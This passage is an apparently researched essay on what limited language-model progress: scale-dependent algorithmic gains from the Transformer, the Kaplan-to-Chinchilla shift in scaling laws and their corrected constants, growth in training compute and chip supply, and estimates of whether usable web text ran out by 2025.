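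The loss of a language model often follows a curve of the form

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is the floor that no model can beat and α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Two algorithms reach the same loss when

A_old·C_old^(−α_old) = A_new·C_new^(−α_new),

which means that the gain, C_old/C_new, is proportional to

C_new^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves the algorithm further.

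### An estimate of 22,000-fold

The best-known statistical estimate assumes that gains do not depend on scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published perplexities on three standard collections of text. They fitted

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. Better algorithms thus act like extra weights or extra text.

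By this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every seven to eight months, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, which later papers usually quote for 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so it still accounts for slightly under two thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Early researchers rarely trained models large enough for anyone to observe one.

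They estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 9.6, with an interval from 4.3 to 34.5. This is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Their formula assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so the estimate barely changes with scale, from 8.4 at 10²² FLOP to 9.6 at 10²⁵. They also cite a 2017 Transformer that matched a 2014 LSTM system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute, but three years of other improvements also separate those two systems.

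Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* disputes the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Some are ahead, and each laboratory chooses how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. If the leaders also use the most data, the formula attributes gains from their algorithms to their data and understates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let the leaders use less data, the formula overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, when true progress was 45% a year, the estimate could be 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

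The ninefold overstatement mentioned earlier comes from comparing two estimates of the exponent β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. The rate of progress is another coefficient divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and applied literally it seems to overcorrect. A rate nine times slower would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, about 3, which is lower than most estimates for the Transformer alone.

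### Comparing LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights on the same tokens of web text, searching for good learning rates separately for each family. One version of the Transformer had modern components. In a second, "retro" version, they reverted four of these components to resemble an early Transformer. The LSTMs had a single layer because a second layer made them worse at every size tested.

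Taking the floor E as 1.9, they found that the loss above it fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of that loss for the LSTM and about 19% for the Transformer. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, a perplexity of about 80, it needed 29 times as much. The second figure probably already involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve reaches that loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which appears to be beyond the largest LSTM trained in the experiments. At the compute of leading models in 2017, the Transformer's estimated gain in compute efficiency is about 77-fold.

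The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the refinements since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size. They also gave less in combination than separately. Tests of the four components one at a time, on a network of 3.6 million weights, implied a total gain of 3.55, but together they gave 1.33. The shortfall mentioned earlier, 7.9 instead of 21.7, is for the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. Removing one part probably does more damage than that part is worth, because the other parts were tuned to it. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

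The paper's revised version extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for leading models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data, known as the shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, gives a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else combined gives 2.6-fold. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times larger.

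These totals are uncertain because the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves had to be extended across five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that there might be better settings for large LSTMs, which few researchers have studied. The size of the 2023 gain is therefore weak evidence, although the gap within the measured range is much better supported.

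The experiments probably understate the Transformer's advantage for two reasons. They used texts of only 128 tokens and backpropagated the LSTM's gradients through 32, which gave the Transformer little distant context to exploit. They also counted arithmetic rather than time, so an LSTM that left a GPU half idle looked no worse. The benefit of parallel training therefore comes on top of the figures of 7.9 and 29.

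Other studies disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study that also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and two other studies that found little difference between architectures.

### Replies

Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, concedes much of the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho calls Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and finds it plausible that gains grow with scale. But Ho objects to the "heroically" long extrapolation and thinks that better data explain a large part of the progress. Neither the original estimate nor the experiments directly measured the contribution of better data. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before the reply without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent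 gains can't easily explain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes shows how the statistical method could mislead. He imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only made their models larger. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the method would show tenfold algorithmic progress over those years, even though no algorithm had improved. Byrnes guesses that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, but says he has no experience training such models.

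Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. One split that fits is 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better text. The split is guesswork, but it is consistent with Ho's view that selecting good pages mattered as well as having many.

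Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the experiments understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token, with a constant twofold gain. Other studies put that gain at 7-fold or 20-fold and found that it grows with compute. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought also calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute needed for a given loss would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. The Transformer would have accounted for almost all of that slower progress.

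### Was architecture the limit, or did compute make it so?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic gains depend on scale and show what follows in an extreme case. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T. They consider instead

capability = min(A, T)·T.

With architecture A = 100 and compute T = 10, capability is 100, and a better architecture adds nothing. With T = 1,000, capability is 100,000, and raising A to 1,000 multiplies it by ten. In this model, architecture can't limit capability until T exceeds A.

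Even at the small scale of the experiments, the Transformer needed only a little over an eighth of the compute to match an LSTM. The fitted curves also imply that it would have matched an LSTM trained with AlexNet's compute, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, using roughly a twentieth as much. The architecture would therefore have been useful in 2012 if language researchers had been willing to use as much compute on one model as the Toronto team used on images.

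By 2017 the Transformer's advantage was far larger. A laboratory that kept its LSTM would have needed about 77 times the compute to reach the same loss, and web text cost little to collect. The Transformer did better than the kind of LSTM available in 2017 both in translation, with the data held fixed, and in experiments on web text. Gundlach and colleagues left out later redesigns such as the xLSTM, which may do better, but laboratories did not have them at the time. The evidence strongly supports the view that architecture was the limiting input for language models in 2017. It only moderately supports the view that the growth of compute had made it so, because the evidence that the gap was widening comes mainly from one set of small models.

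Growing compute may also have made the Transformer easier to discover. Forethought argues that with enough compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat a good LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers could not have missed it for long. At the scale of most language research before 2015, the advantage would have been smaller and easier to mistake for better tuning.

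## Were large language models short of compute or of data from 2020 to 2023?

By 2019 language researchers had an architecture that could make use of more compute, and far more web text than any model had read. A developer with a fixed amount of compute then had to choose between a larger model and a longer training run. Training a Transformer with N weights on D tokens takes about

C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which makes six operations in all. For the same compute, a model with twice the weights can therefore read only half as much text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised spending most new compute on size. Two years later DeepMind showed that this advice had left the largest models with too little training text, although more text was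 available.

### The advice to build bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along smooth curves, now called scaling laws:

- in proportion to N^(−0.076), if text was plentiful;
- in proportion to D^(−0.095), if the model was large enough;
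- in proportion to C^(−0.050), if the developer divided the compute well between size and text.

Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute lowered it by about 3%. These gains were small but continued over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate in advance how much a larger budget would lower the loss. The network's exact shape had little effect.

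Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of compute, C, was to increase model size, N, as C^0.73 and training data, D, as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so stopping their training early made better use of compute. They estimated that training a model to about 10% above its lowest reachable loss, instead of the usual 2%, would achieve the same result with 2.7 times as many weights but 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

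"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its advice could not hold indefinitely. Under its rule, the amount of training text grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what the paper's own law for dataset size allows. The paper put this point at roughly a trillion weights, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction, and described it as still many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had used more than a third of that compute.

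### GPT-3 as a test

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of any earlier language model that used all its weights for every token. They write that they followed Kaplan and colleagues' analysis in training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical, but they did not go as far as Kaplan's rule implied. As Gundlach and colleagues write the rule, it called for about 510 billion weights and 100 billion tokens at GPT-3's compute, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

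The loss kept falling close to the predicted curve as compute grew another hundredfold. GPT-3 also learned tasks from a few examples placed in its input, without any change to its weights. It scored 86.4% this way on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the previous record was 68.0%. Larger models generally gained more from such examples than smaller ones.

This was strong evidence that larger models were better. But all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether a smaller model trained for longer would have matched GPT-3 using the same compute.

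OpenAI had not run out of text either. Its filtered collection held about 500 billion tokens, and OpenAI left about 260 billion of them unused. Training used less than half of the 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI repeated Wikipedia and some other sources two or three times because it considered them better.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

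1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss formed a valley, with models on one side too small and models on the other trained too briefly. The bottom of the valley gave the best size.
3. They fitted a formula to all the final losses.

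The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is again the floor. The second term, the size term, is the extra loss from having a finite number of weights, and the third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 by the three methods, compared with Kaplan's C^0.73. Weights and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold. In a direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion weights, close to the new recommendation, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's.

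DeepMind had recently trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights, on more than four times as much text. The last column below shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight | 6ND (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
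| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | – |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four. Its average score on BIG-bench, another broad collection of tasks, was 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took less compute to run.

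The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind calls the two compute budgets equal, but the approximation gives Chinchilla 17% more. Chinchilla was also trained with an improved version of gradient descent and a more precise stored copy of its weights. In a test on a model with 680 million weights, these two changes clearly lowered the loss on their own. Some test questions may also have appeared in the larger training set. The smaller experiments, which held the training method fixed, are better evidence for the rule. Chinchilla showed that the rule still worked at the scale of the leading models.

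### What GPT-3 was short of

The formula can show which of its two terms was costing a model more. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3,

size term = 406.4/(175 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.06,

data term = 410.7/(300 billion)^0.28 ≈ 0.25.

The shortage of training text thus raised the loss four times as much as the shortage of weights. Which input was limiting also depends on how much compute each requires. Because C ≈ 6ND, 1% more weights and 1% more tokens require the same extra compute. The extra weights lower the loss by about 1% of α times the size term, and the extra tokens by about 1% of β times the data term. These products would be equal in a well-balanced model, but here they are 0.021 and 0.070, so extra compute would have been 3.4 times as effective if used for more text rather than a larger model.

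The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, whereas Chinchilla itself used 20 and the other two methods also gave about 20. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the total too small. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit worse still.

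The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both versions to GPT-3.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Data term | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Best weights for the same compute | 25 billion | 53 billion |
| Best tokens for the same compute | 2.1 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
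| Compute a balanced model needs to match GPT-3 | 34% of GPT-3's | 61% of GPT-3's |

The correction barely changes the predicted loss, but it moves about half of the data term into the floor, the part of the loss that more text cannot reduce. The model was still short of text, though less severely. Using extra compute to train on more text would have reduced the loss 2.3 times as much as using it to add parameters, rather than 3.4 times, and OpenAI wasted about two fifths of its compute rather than two thirds.

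With the corrected constants, a 105-billion-weight model trained once on OpenAI's whole filtered collection would have used the same compute as GPT-3 and achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. This estimate assumes every token is equally useful, which OpenAI did not believe. Even so, OpenAI already had the text. GPT-3 was short of training data only in the sense that nobody knew how much a model of its size could use, so the missing input was knowledge of how to allocate compute.

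Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia trained in 2021, is a more extreme case. Its two terms add up to 0.178 under the corrected formula. A balanced model could have reached 0.175 with GPT-3's compute, which was less than 40% of Megatron-Turing's.

These figures are extrapolated, because GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest model used to fit the formula. The formula also fits badly for a few runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, which Besiroglu and colleagues left out, and GPT-3's ratio was closer to those runs' than to Chinchilla's. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that formulas fitted at a single ratio of tokens to weights predict much less well at other ratios, though this is less of a danger here because DeepMind's runs covered many ratios. The formula may also be too simple because it just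 adds the size and data terms. A formula in *Skaling* (2026) that lets the two interact, as Kaplan's did, had lower errors in most of that paper's tests.

The main conclusion holds despite this, since the second method supports it without any formula for the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the practical guidance robust. We can therefore be highly confident that the largest models of 2020 and 2021 had too many weights for the amount of text they were trained on, though how much compute this wasted is much less certain.

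The ratio of 20 tokens per weight isn't universal either. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimises only the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer then costs less. Developers wanted even more text once they began to count the cost of running their models.

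### Why Kaplan's result differed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how fast the need for text grows with compute because of how they handled the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the small steps at the end reduce the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from the middle of long runs to represent shorter ones. The learning rate was still high at those points, so short training looked worse than it was. The distortion was largest for small budgets, which seemed to need more text than they did, so the increase in text needed from small to large budgets looked too small.

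Later work found other causes that probably mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the weights that convert tokens into vectors, because the curves looked cleaner without them. These weights can make up most of a small model but are a tiny fraction of a large one. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists models that range from 5.2 million to 902 million weights, a 174-fold increase. By Kaplan's count, the same models range from 0.33 million to 826 million, a 2,500-fold increase. Leaving out these weights therefore makes model size appear to grow much faster with compute than it does.

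Most of Kaplan's models were small enough for this to matter, and many had fewer than 100 million weights. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) started from Chinchilla's formula, counted weights as Kaplan did, looked only at small models, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies* also traced part of the gap to training settings that suited large models better than small ones, and found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential.

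The mistake was thus one of measurement, and correcting it took hundreds of training runs, most of them larger than Kaplan's, but no new hardware or text. Few organisations could afford those runs, so a shortage of compute for experiments may have delayed the correction.

### How fast training compute grew

Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before that. A group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Their compute seemed to double only every ten months, but that estimate was based on 16 models and the difference might have been noise. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, both for notable models in general and for the leading ones. For leading language models,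 it estimated a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from 4 to 6. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

Compute was growing 5-fold a year, so the two shortages can be compared in months of growth. By the corrected constants, dividing GPT-3's compute perfectly between model size and training data would have been worth as much as having 1.6 times the compute, a gain developers made every four months. By the published constants, it would have been worth about eight months of growth. The loss would have increased if developers had kept following the old rule, and for 2023 Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3.7-fold saving in compute, or nearly ten months of growth.

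Correcting the balance was therefore a valuable improvement, but one that could be made only once. From 2022, when developers knew the right balance, further progress by this route needed more compute, because each extra token and each extra weight added arithmetic. More text was still available, since Chinchilla's training used only about a fifth of DeepMind's collected news articles and an eighth of its computer code. This supports moderate confidence that compute was the limiting input for leading language models for most of 2020 to 2023. Data quality and training methods were also improving during this period, and the scaling laws hold both fixed.

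### Chip performance, supply and willingness to spend

A developer can lack compute because chips are too slow, because there are too few to buy, or because nobody will pay for them.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. Since 2018, the main driver has probably been the use of more chips in each training run, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for 40% to 48% of the growth. Longer training runs account for about a third, which leaves roughly a quarter or less for better chips.

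Using thousands of chips together was also difficult. GPT-3 was too large for one GPU's memory, so OpenAI had to split both its layers and its matrix multiplications across many GPUs. Epoch AI notes that such work often needed a dedicated engineering team. A lab with enough chips could therefore still be unable to train a model of this size.

Willingness to spend seems to have been the tighter limit in 2020. Epoch AI collected rough outside estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, in 2017, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The estimates may assume different prices for chip time, but a company had evidently been willing to spend several times as much on a Go program. GPT-3 also used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A company could have bought the chips for a larger language model sooner if it had expected the model to be worth the money.

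The scaling laws gave developers a reason to spend more on compute, and spending rose. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the cost rises about 14-fold in three years. Much of this trend predates the scaling laws, so they can't have been its only cause.

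During the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to deliver its A100, then its best chip for AI. Demand for computers to work from home contributed to the shortage, so high prices are weak evidence of how much the shortage held back language models. Epoch AI had only anecdotal evidence that the shortage affected training runs.

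Demand for AI chips caused the shortage of 2023. After the success of ChatGPT, companies ordered more of Nvidia's H100 chips than Nvidia could deliver, and many buyers waited for months. In September Mark Liu, chairman of the chip manufacturer TSMC, said that the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs. The obstacle was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and Liu expected it to take about a year and a half to resolve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* still lists packaging as a bottleneck in AI chip production in 2025, along with high-bandwidth memory but not the processors themselves.

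Buyers who had the money for chips but waited months to get them were limited by supply rather than by willingness to spend. But the shortage did not obviously slow the largest training runs, whose compute kept growing by 4 to 5 times a year. The leading developers had the backing of large cloud companies and could probably get chips before other buyers. The evidence that supply replaced willingness to spend as the main limit in 2023 is therefore moderate for smaller companies and universities, and weak for the few leading developers.

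## Had usable text begun to run out by 2025?

Compute was growing about 5-fold a year, so under the Chinchilla rule training text had to grow by a factor of roughly √5, or 2.2, each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) put the growth of web text at only 3% a year. At those rates demand would eventually overtake supply, and by the end of 2024 some prominent researchers thought that it had. But even if human text is finite and each extra token is worth less than the one before, a shortage of text may not have held back the best models of 2025.

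### How much text there is

The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected language models to use up all high-quality text in about 2024, and before 2026 at the latest. They expected low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. They defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and edited collections such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all.

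Two years later Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date to 2028. They estimated the stock of public human text in four steps:

1. They took Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. These central figures give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
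3. They judged that between 10% and 40% of web text, once duplicates are gone, is good enough for training.
4. They judged that training on the same text several times is worth as much as having two to five times more of it.

Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2, or about 330 trillion. The published estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct text, and the rest come from counting that text again when it is reused in training.

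As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text from the number of people writing it instead of the number of pages. Internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and the total across years is about 3,100 trillion. This total includes social media posts that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound and is consistent with the lower estimate based on pages.

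Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest published ones had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in less than three and a half years. The full projection also accounts for limits on compute and gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The median date thus moved by four years between two forecasts published less than two years apart, almost entirely because of revised assumptions rather than new writing. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than edited collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Allowing for repeated use of the same text raised it another two to five times. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more high-quality text than existed according to the 2022 forecast.

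We can still be highly confident that demand for text would exhaust the stock if it kept growing at the same rate. Demand was growing 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues allow for supply to grow by at most 10%. Even a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date of exhaustion by only a little over two and a half years. We can be much less confident about the date, because it depends on what counts as usable text, and that changed quickly.

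Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which is based on 100 trillion tokens of unique text. The most recent figure is from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026), Nesov assumes up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of it text. That half would match Epoch AI's figure, but Nesov gives no derivation.

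### How much text the largest runs needed

At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion weights. Training it would take

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI. At this ratio, training on D tokens takes 0.3·D² FLOP, so a run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give a higher limit, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they expect the stock to be nearer 400 trillion tokens by the time models are trained on all of it.

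Developers often train models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight, partly because smaller models cost less to run. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 used over 200 tokens per weight, about ten times that ratio. With compute held fixed, raising the ratio k-fold takes √k times as much text, so a tenfold increase takes about 3.2 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they exceeded the Chinchilla ratio 5-fold, and by 2025 if they exceeded it 100-fold.

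The other reason is that mixture-of-experts networks do best with more tokens per active weight than ordinary networks. Nesov starts from about 40 tokens per weight, the ratio that Meta found best for a large ordinary model, and triples it to 120 for a network with an eighth of its weights active. At that ratio, training on D tokens takes 0.05·D² FLOP, so a run of 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use up 300 trillion tokens.

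| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per weight | Tokens at 120 per active weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Largest of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 66 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Largest of 2027, Nesov's projection | 6 × 10²⁷ | 140 trillion | 350 trillion |
| Run that uses up 300 trillion at 20 per weight | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 300 trillion | 730 trillion |

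The table assumes that all the compute went into pre-training. At the lower ratio, the largest run of 2025 needed less than half of the unique text available. At the higher ratio, it needed all of that text once, and runs could still have grown by repeating it. Nesov counts images and other data as well as text and sees no shortfall until 2027. Leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check which column is more accurate.

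### Reasons to think that text was already short

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's designers, made the most quoted claim that data was running out in a December 2024 talk: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, use the remark to introduce their claim that pre-training is moving from a shortage of compute to a shortage of data. Around the time of the talk, unnamed employees of leading laboratories were reportedly disappointed by pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and a lack of good text was one possible reason. This evidence is testimony, and Sutskever's remark is about the supply of new data, not about whether any particular model had too little. Yu and Xiong's argument is about the next generation of models, which they expect to need about ten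 times more text than exists.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues documented in 2024 that many websites had also begun to block the programs that collect text for AI training. Epoch AI's estimate adjusts for quality and repetition but not for blocked pages. The effect on quantity is probably modest. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing a quarter of the stock would bring the date of full use forward by four months, and losing half by less than ten. Older copies of many pages also survive in archives such as Common Crawl. Blocking could do more harm to quality if the sites that do it have the best or newest writing.

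A total for the whole web can also hide shortages in particular languages and fields. A language that accounts for a thousandth of the 100 trillion tokens of usable text would have 100 billion tokens, which would suit a model with 5 billion weights and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of compute, about the scale of GPT-2. The shortage is less severe than this suggests, because a model can carry over much of what it learns from other languages. For mathematics, one filtered collection of web pages that researchers use to improve existing models has only 73 billion tokens.

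### Repeating the best text

Until about 2023, developers of large models usually avoided training on the same text twice. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues then tested how repetition affects training. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that the gains from further passes shrank rapidly. A developer that lost three quarters of its text could thus make up most of the loss by repeating the rest. The formula Muennighoff and colleagues fitted implies that repetition can be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues capped their own allowance at five times, because the highest values would need a very wasteful number of passes.

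Kim and colleagues dispute part of Muennighoff's formula, in which more passes over the same text never raise the loss. In Kim's experiments, the loss on new text started to rise after enough passes because the model overfitted. Muennighoff's team knew about such runs and removed most of them before fitting the formula.

It is also uncertain whether text can be repeated four times with little loss at today's scale. A reader of Nesov's earlier essay *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that Muennighoff's team tested datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A collection of 40 trillion tokens may already contain the same facts many times in different words, so a second pass would add less. Nesov agreed that returns diminish but replied that the usual scaling laws already include this effect.

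Repetition works best together with filtering. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model did best when trained on roughly the highest-quality tenth of a web collection, and using the other nine tenths was no better than repeating that tenth.

Additional text also improves a model less as the total grows. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.03, while doubling 40 trillion tokens would lower it by about 0.005. The second figure is a long extrapolation, but fitted formulas and controlled experiments both strongly support the trend. This alone doesn't make text the limiting input, because returns to compute diminish too.

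### Trading compute for text

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could be with very little text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which by the Chinchilla ratio would suit a model with 10 million weights. The models they trained had 150 million to 1.4 billion. With standard methods, both extra passes over the text and extra weights eventually led to overfitting, and the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

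One old remedy that helped was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if many examples support it. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one, and at that setting larger models were always better. Another was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions, as AlexNet's designers had done in 2012.

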